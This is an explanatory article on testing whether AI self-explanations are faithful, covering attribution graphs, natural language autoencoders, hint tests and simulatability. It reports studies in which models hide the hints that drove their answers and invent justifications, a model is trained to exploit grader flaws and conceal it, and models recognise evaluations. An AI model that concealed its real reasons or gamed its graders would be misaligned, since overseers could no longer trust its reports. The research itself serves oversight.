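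Both claims can be right if they apply to different statements. "The letter shows that the applicant has repaid the car loan" is a statement about the world, and the officer can safely act on it after checking the letter. "I recommended refusal because of the debt figure" is a statement about the model, and someone who corrects the figure and expects a different recommendation needs it to be true of the model. The concession is correct only for the second kind of statement.

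Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend self-explanations both for helping people decide and for uses that require a record of what the model relied on. These include helping developers debug models and helping regulators and affected people understand and contest automated decisions. The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test any of these uses. An American refusal letter also requires such a record, because a sound argument for refusing the applicant isn't enough if the model relied on something else.

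Checking each argument separately can also miss discrimination. Suppose two applicants have the same income, the same debts and two years in their jobs. A language model recommends refusing one, with the argument that two years is a short time, and approving the other, with the argument that their income is steady. The officer can confirm both facts. But if the model treated the applicants differently because of their names, the officer can't tell from either argument, and an officer who sees only one of the files has no reason to suspect it. A risk manager could discover the problem by submitting the same file under different names.

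The argument view also depends on readers being able to check the argument. A doctor may be able to evaluate the case for a drug dose that a patient may have to take on trust. Software can help, but not yet reliably. Chen and colleagues built a tool that splits a trace into steps, looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. Across 13 traces of 28 to 154 steps, it caught an average of about 80 percent of the wrong steps, but only about 30 percent of the steps it flagged were wrong. In one trace, it mistook a statement about sums of consecutive integers for a factual error, then flagged a run of later steps that depended on that statement.

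Someone who wants an argument will usually find a better one in the final answer than in the trace or its summary, because training shapes the answer for human readers, while the trace mainly has to help the model reach it. The loan officer could ask the model to list the documents it relied on, show the calculation and state its assumptions. The officer could then check the list against the file and, if the list included the missing account number, call the car lender.

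## Looking inside a language model and putting the findings into words

Checking whether a language model's self-explanation is true requires evidence beyond more text from the same model. Researchers can get some of this evidence by studying the model's activations directly. But hardly anyone can use the findings until researchers turn them into diagrams and sentences. These are also presented explanations, and they can leave things out or get them wrong.

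### How researchers build an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, reached particular answers. Their main tool was the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one token of output. Single neurons are poor building blocks for such a diagram, because most of them do several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe an alternative:

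1. Train a substitute for part of the model. It imitates the neurons' outputs using *features*, components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. (For a scoring model, "feature" means an input, but these are internal.) The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. Run the prompt and record the active features. Wherever the substitute's values differ from the model's, add an error term to make up the difference.
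3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one up or down. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two.
4. Discard whatever contributes little to the output. The researchers can typically remove nine-tenths of the items and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones into a simpler diagram.
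6. Suppress or boost features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two kinds of parallel path. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model's answer is 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

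When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in that conversation, and found the same features as before. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the features for "ends in 6". The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. That answer is consistent with the model's account, because carrying the one also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Better evidence against the account is that the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for the numbers' rough sizes, the last-digit path worked as before. In the school method, the tens column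 depends on the result of the ones column, so the two parts wouldn't be this independent.

The graph is also incomplete. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have made the model answer 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91.

The model's description is good enough for a user who only wants to check the sum. It would mislead an engineer investigating wrong sums, because it suggests looking for a forgotten carry. It also doesn't show where else the model uses the same features. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model predict 1995 as the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

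### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph for this completion, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

This graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" features had represented large southern cities, for example, there would have been no reason to expect this answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital,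 as expected from the graph.

The test works because its outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds. Even so, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" only partly explains the output, because the graph also contains a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step path.

### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The cases show that a model can plan a rhyme or reason in two steps internally, but they don't show how often it does so.

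The substitute model causes some of the difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer language model, using prompts that the language model completed correctly but without high confidence. The two models predicted the same next token in only half the cases. For a single prompt, the error terms make the outputs match exactly, but the substitute may still compute them through different steps. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different in the layers after that.

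Error terms can also hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. When a user disguised a request for malware with erratic spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why because the graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of error terms.

The original graphs also took the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, as given. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered B because a feature associated with option B was active, and skipped how it knew that 1945 was right. (Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to attention, though many questions about it remain open.)

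The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Even in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues could test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, they at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They expect labelling to be much harder for something like a refusal, which has many gradations and no complete list of cases.

The published diagrams show none of this directly. Lindsey and colleagues call them "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and report that the raw graphs were not much use without an interactive display. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the announcement for general readers, reduces the work on addition to a few sentences. Researchers were mostly looking at the substitute, but the announcement compares the method to a microscope, which suggests that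 they were looking at the model itself. It does warn that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and that the tools may introduce artefacts.

According to the same announcement, understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A loan application with payslips and bank statements can run to thousands of words, so no lender could produce such an explanation for every refusal.

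### From an activation to a paragraph

A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), produces English directly instead of a diagram. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced it. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation, which is a list of numbers from one layer of the original model at one token. The software inserts the activation into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, estimates the original numbers from those paragraphs alone.

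Researchers train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. They don't need labels for what the activations mean. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This goal doesn't require readable English, and without preparation the verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Later training penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. Some of the descriptions' style, and possibly some of their content, therefore comes from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model.

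The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² means squared distance. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After the preparatory training the score was usually 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 percent of what guessing the average would give, not that 70 percent of the sentences are true.

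### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The model's line could then end in "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit".

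The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Inserting the edited activation instead of adding the difference had no effect on Opus 4.6. The successes are evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the failures leave a lot unexplained.

Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edit contained the word the researchers hoped to see. A second experiment avoided this. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's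 public API.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and being sceptical of individual factual claims.

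Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' open models and found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. (An unsupported claim could still be true of the activation, if the model had inferred something the text didn't state.) However, a separate language model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

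In one of their examples, the source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included three made-up details, including the name "Kristopher Ellis." The description would help a reader predict what kind of text came next, but it would mislead anyone who needed the name.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models using the same recipe, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as training continued.

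Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, helps explain why false details survive. He took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions of a released NLA and changed each to a false alternative. The reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2 percent of them, though the test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. The reconstruction also held up when he paraphrased the descriptions but got much worse when he hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist.

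### Identifying a state without describing it

False statements about the text are easy to check, but statements about what the model is doing are harder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that the reconstruction score provides no evidence for these statements about the model.

Suppose an NLA produced this description while a language model read the refused applicant's file: "A credit file with heavy debts; the model is looking for grounds to refuse." The first half identifies the activation. The second half, which the loan officer would care about most, describes what the activation does. It raises the score only if its words bring the rebuilt numbers closer to the target, and "The model is checking the arithmetic" would score just as well if it brought them equally close.

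Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick the right person, but the description isn't evidence of what that person did. The Dallas experiment could have shown that the "Texas" explanation was wrong, but a reconstruction can be good even when the account of what an internal state does is false.

They are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely concede the point, acknowledging that nothing in the training objective requires a description to relate to the activation's meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text.

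The researchers base their case for the method on other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

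Researchers tested auditing tools on a version of Claude that they had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its responses, and to conceal this. Because they knew the hidden motive, they could check whether auditors found it. According to Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. Most attempts still failed, but this was a real improvement over auditors with other tools, which succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

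Šekrst and Geld accept that the findings were checked independently, but think some of the checks show less than claimed. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the edited description may have worked much like an extra instruction. The result shows that the activation influenced the choice, but not that the activation was a "belief" about rewards.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They compared tests with ordinary use, made test prompts more realistic, and adjusted the model's activations towards or away from awareness. The NLA measure generally changed as they expected, but an activation that merely represented "this prompt looks artificial" would have changed in the same way.

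A developer who wants more realistic tests can use the measure on either reading, but claiming that the model suspected a test and kept quiet about it requires the stronger reading, which the experiments don't establish. The objection is much weaker in the Russian case, because the description led to a guess about the training data that could easily have been wrong.

NLA descriptions are hardest to check where people would most like to use them, which is when an ordinary model is suspected of hiding its aims. No one has planted a motive in such a model to compare the description with, and there may be no other way to confirm it.

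### Attempts at a fix

NLAs are already used regularly to check models before release. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that Anthropic's researchers used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that nobody had mentioned.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a language model judge that rewarded accurate claims and penalised inaccurate ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using it only for a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate without making them much vaguer.

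The judge compared claims with the source text and with possible continuations of it. Under its instructions, claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, "earn nothing and cost nothing". The fix therefore makes claims about the text, such as "a credit file with heavy debts", more reliable, but it doesn't directly improve claims about the model's inner state, such as "the model is looking for grounds to refuse". An NLA that gets more of the text right might also make readers more willing to believe its other claims.

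Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other ways of reading activations were no better than reading the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A refused applicant is asking for that kind of prediction when they want to know whether a different debt figure would have changed the recommendation.

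Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two kinds of claim in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. They would mark claims about what an activation does as hypotheses until someone has tested them. One way to test a claim, as in the rhyme experiment, is to edit it, rebuild the activation, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. This assumes that the verbalizer is no more accurate about the model than about the text, which is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured whether it is true.

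### How the wording changed for the public

Anthropic published the technical paper and the announcement on the same day, and they describe the same results in noticeably different terms.

| Subject | Technical paper | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What an NLA produces | "plausible interpretations of model internals" | "Claude's thoughts" turned into text |
| A model that broke a rule in a training task | The descriptions "suggest" reasoning about a grader | NLAs "revealed" thoughts about avoiding detection |
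| Evaluation awareness | A relative measure, with no evidence of calibration | NLAs "indicate" awareness on 26 percent of problems in a coding test |

The announcement also contrasts NLAs with earlier tools whose results trained researchers had to interpret, and says the new method "does speak for itself". It later explains that the descriptions can be wrong, that claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify, and that Anthropic looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them. Someone who read only the headline and the first few paragraphs would miss these caveats. Šekrst and Geld cite news coverage that described NLAs as revealing a model's actual thoughts.

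They slightly overstate how much more careful the paper is than the announcement. The paper's own summary refers to cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Its later sections are more cautious and explain that nobody can observe what the model believes.

The 26 percent figure depends on a counting rule that the paper calls arbitrary. The researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. Sampling 100 tokens would probably have given a higher figure for the same model and problems. It would have been more accurate to tell the public that, on 26 percent of the problems, at least one of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test.

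## Checking the explanation against the model

Most tests of an explanation only require changing the model's input and comparing the results, so anyone who can run the model twice can do them. They don't require access to the model's activations. Few companies can experiment on a language model's activations, and customers of a hosted model can't see them. A company can run these tests before any user sees the explanation.

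Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check. If a refusal letter promises approval at debt payments of 26 percent of income, the lender can enter 26 percent and see whether the model approves. A reason such as "your debt payments were too high" is harder to check because it doesn't specify what should happen when the figure changes.

### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

In a deletion test, the tester removes the inputs that the explanation names and runs the model again. If those inputs mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing others does. The BMW researchers used a version of this test, replacing inputs with random values in the order SHAP had ranked them. In a complementary test, the tester keeps only the named inputs and checks whether the model still produces the same output.

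A tester can't remove a number from a loan application without replacing it with another value. For the refused applicant, who scored 360 and needed 400, the result depends on which replacement the tester chooses. The average values are the same as earlier: $50,000, 35 percent and three years.

| Input removed | Score with zero in its place | Score with the average in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 200 | 400 |
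| Debt payments | 480 | 375 |
| Time in job | 340 | 370 |

When removed inputs are replaced with zeros, only removing debt payments turns the refusal into an approval, but when they are replaced with averages, only removing income does. A lender should therefore test an explanation with the same comparison the explanation uses. If the letter compares the applicant with the average applicant, the test should use average values.

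A pass shows that the output depends on the named inputs, given those replacements. The explanation could still omit other inputs that mattered just as much, or misdescribe how the model combined them. A failure isn't conclusive either, because when either of two factors would have been enough for a refusal, as with the missed payment and the bankruptcy, the tester has to remove both together to see their effect.

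A deletion test can also be circular. Some attribution methods for text, as Sun describes them, delete or mask each word and measure how much the output changes. Their explanations will do well on the test because it largely repeats the measurement that produced them.

A tester can check a written explanation by removing something from the input, measuring how far the answer shifts, and seeing whether the explanation mentioned what was removed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this test to eight open models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers used editing software to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph, then compared the models' answers and explanations for the original and edited versions.

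The simplest score can make almost any model look good because it counts a failure only when the answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object. If removing an object changes the answer for 20 pictures out of 1,000, and the explanations mention it in none of those 20 cases, the score is still 98 percent. The researchers found that such scores were often close to the maximum, so they also measured whether explanations were more likely to mention an object when removing it shifted the answer's probability a lot. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer did worse on this measure than explanations written afterwards. It sometimes omitted objects that mattered a lot and mentioned objects that hardly mattered.

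Editing can also disturb a picture in ways unrelated to the missing object. As a control, the researchers ran pictures through the same software without removing anything, and the answers shifted less. A lender testing a language model could similarly reformat a file without deleting any facts. Even with quality filters, the researchers judged the edit and its description correct in only 88 percent of a sample they checked by hand, so the scores include some error from the test itself.

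### Scrambling the weights

A randomisation test checks the method that produces explanations. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random or shuffled ones, applies the same method to the same input, and compares the new explanation with the original. The test requires access to the weights.

The loan formula has weights of 4 for income, −3 for debt payments and 10 for time in the job. Suppose the tester shuffles them to −3, 10 and 4. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant now gains 30 points for income instead of losing 40, and gains 50 for debt payments instead of losing 15. An attribution method's output should reflect these changes. If the reasons it gives stay the same, they don't describe the weights and may only reflect what is unusual about the application.

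Readers might not notice such a fault. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that people sometimes prefer explanation methods that convey little about how a model behaves.

Passing the scrambled-weights test shows only that an explanation depends somehow on the model's weights. A method that got every sign wrong, and so showed a low income as having helped a refused applicant, would pass easily. The test is useful for rejecting bad methods, and a lender needs to run it only once for each method and model. It is no use for checking a language model's explanations of itself, because a language model with scrambled weights can't write a sensible sentence.

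### Planting a hint

The true reason for most outputs is unknown, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with. Hint tests supply a known reason. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic published such an experiment on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The questions were multiple choice, and some of the hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. There were six types of hint:

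- the opinion of someone such as a Stanford professor
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a visual pattern that gave the answer away
- metadata attached to the question that included the answer
- information about what the grading system would accept
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

When the hints affected the answers, Claude mentioned them in its reasoning trace 25 percent of the time on average, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

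Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time, and they often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked what increases the risk of cancer and sees a hint that the answer is fish. It writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

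Anthropic called the scenarios somewhat contrived, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's ordinary traces were false. Anthropic also noted that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace. On a harder task, a model might have to write out more of its real reasoning.

#### Newer models, and the trouble with scoring them

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the model disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. The models disclosed a hint about unauthorised access 79 percent of the time, but one about their own supposed earlier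 answer only 36 percent of the time.

For DeepSeek R1, Young's figure was 74.8 percent, almost double Anthropic's. His hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the two studies, but the scoring method also affects the figure. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found disclosure in 74.4 percent of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raised this to 82.6 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7 percent.

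The scorers disagreed most about hints that appealed to an expert's opinion, where the panel method found 97 percent disclosure and Claude Sonnet 4 found 54 percent. A trace can mention the expert and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and it is debatable whether that counts as disclosure. The models' rankings also depended on the scorer, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone comparing two models should therefore score both in the same way and ignore small differences between published figures.

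Users usually see the answer and perhaps a summary, so disclosing the hint in the trace may not help them. By a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He thinks this suggests that models systematically suppress what they have acknowledged in their reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models were told to select one answer, so there was little reason to discuss the hint in it. Either way, a company that runs a hint test should score the text its users will see.

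#### Hints that arrive through a tool

A language model working on a loan application might fetch emails and bank statements with software tools instead of getting everything in the loan officer's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference in how information arrives affects what a model discloses. In its scenarios, a model had to take a position on an issue such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The scenarios also included evidence of the user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative.

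The evidence was worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was also either a direct summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers counted a trace as disclosing the influence only if it contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They did not count traces that only mentioned that the user was conservative.

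In all 15 open-weight models, the disclosure rate among answers that matched the preference was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the evidence came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The rate was also lower for raw material than for summaries in every model. A real application file is mostly raw material that a system retrieves, so a model that passes a hint test in the chat window could easily fail when the same hint appears in a bank statement.

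Some of the matches may be coincidences. The researchers included an answer only if the model took no side when it had no evidence of the user's preference, but a model that does take a side will sometimes take the user's by chance. If models are less influenced by tool results, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidences, which would also lower the disclosure rate. The researchers also wrote the tool calls themselves and looked at only one response each time, so the results may not carry over to longer tasks.

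Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. They measured the share of all answers that followed the preference without disclosing it. The gap in this share between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the share rose for user messages.

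Having another model read the traces didn't add much either. The researchers asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to judge how far each answer had been adapted to a preference. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Giving it the trace as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02 for user messages and made no detectable difference for tool results.

#### What an omission proves

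*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that researchers read too much into omitted hints. A model does many things in parallel, and a written account has to leave most of them out, so a trace without the hint might be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. With more computation, the share of traces that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings.

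*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model might leave a hint out of its reasoning trace. Statements in a trace generally help the model reach its answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. This fits the view of the trace as working memory.

The argument is a fair warning against calling models deceptive, but it matters less to someone who has to rely on the explanation. If a branch manager's email caused a loan refusal and the letter cites debt payments, the applicant has the wrong reason whether the letter is unfaithful or merely incomplete. American lenders are also not allowed to leave out a principal reason.

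Passing a hint test also proves little, because it shows only that the model disclosed certain hints in certain places. Some models may ignore the hint altogether, which leaves nothing to score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this will make hint tests useless as models improve. They still have some use for now, since hints changed 20 to 45 percent of answers in Young's experiment, depending on the model.

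### Predicting what the model will do next

Instead of looking for omissions, the test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. The observer always sees the original question and the model's answer to it. The *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) compares the predictions made with and without the explanation:

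NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. The observer's errors fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions, so the explanations remove 30 percent of them. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

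The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in only one or two features, such as a patient's age. Five language models acted as observers, including four of the 18.

Every model's explanations improved observers' predictions on average, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain, but bigger commercial models didn't do consistently better than smaller ones. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 43 percent for diabetes and 6 percent for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made the predictions worse.

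Individual explanations can be bad even when the average is good. For about 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

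The gain also varied by observer. The two strongest improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12, because the strongest made fewer mistakes to begin with. All five also tended to predict that the model's answer would change when it didn't, and explanations reduced this error. Part of the gain may therefore come from observers predicting fewer changes, which an explanation could bring about without revealing much about the model's reasons. The observers were all language models, so the results don't show how much the explanations would help a loan officer.

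#### Why a false account can pass

Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed that it "carried the 1" when it added 36 and 59, but it had used a different method. This false explanation could still get a perfect score on a test of how much explanations help people predict a model's answers. Suppose an observer who is bad at arithmetic predicts 70 percent of the model's sums correctly. Given a description of the school method, the observer works through each sum column by column. If the model always adds correctly, the observer now gets every prediction right, which is 100 percent of the possible gain.

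Only sums for which the described method and the model's actual method give different answers could expose a false explanation. Someone who suspects one should therefore look at the model's errors. If the model carried digits as described, its wrong sums should often be off by exactly ten, as a person's are when they forget to carry.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that an explanation can score well without being based on the steps the model took. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations produced gains of 28 to 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points and appeared in all five families. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* emphasises it as evidence that models have information about themselves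 that other models lack. That may be right, but explanations written without access to the model's internals produced most of the gain, so a high score is weak evidence that an explanation describes those internals.

The test is still good for many purposes. A risk manager who wants to know how a model will treat the next thousand applications needs correct predictions more than a correct account of the model's steps.

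### Objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. They object mainly to tests that change the input and compare the outputs.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, which affects deletion tests, hint tests and simulatability. In a hint test, a model whose answers vary will sometimes give the hinted one by chance, and the test will then penalise a trace that was right not to mention the hint. The remedy is to run each version several times. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much this matters by calculating the best gain an observer could achieve if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the best possible gain was 78 percent and the measured gain was 36 percent, so randomness explained only part of the shortfall. Most scoring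 models don't have this problem because they give the same output every time.

Small changes to the prompt, such as removing a comma or asking for an explanation, can also change the answer. If a model changes its recommendation after the tester deletes a letter from the file, the cause might be the loss of the letter's content or just the change in layout. Deletion tests and hint tests are the most vulnerable to this problem. A tester can estimate the effect by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding an irrelevant sentence as long as the hint.

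Another objection to testing explanations by deleting words is that language models may ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. Some still classify a review as positive or negative after testers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this could count against the explanation rather than the test. If a model's explanation lists certain words and the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation is doubtful, although the model may have used those words when they were there and something else when they weren't.

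Altered inputs can also look unnatural, so a model may refuse to answer or may respond to an oddity the tester introduced. This is a problem for tests that delete parts of the input or add hints no real user would write. Gema and colleagues found that some models detected that they were being tested. Kimi K2.6 did so in 14 percent of cases when the user's message stated the preference directly. The simulatability experiment mostly avoids the problem by drawing both cases in each pair from real datasets. None of these objections to altered inputs apply to randomisation, because it leaves the input unchanged.

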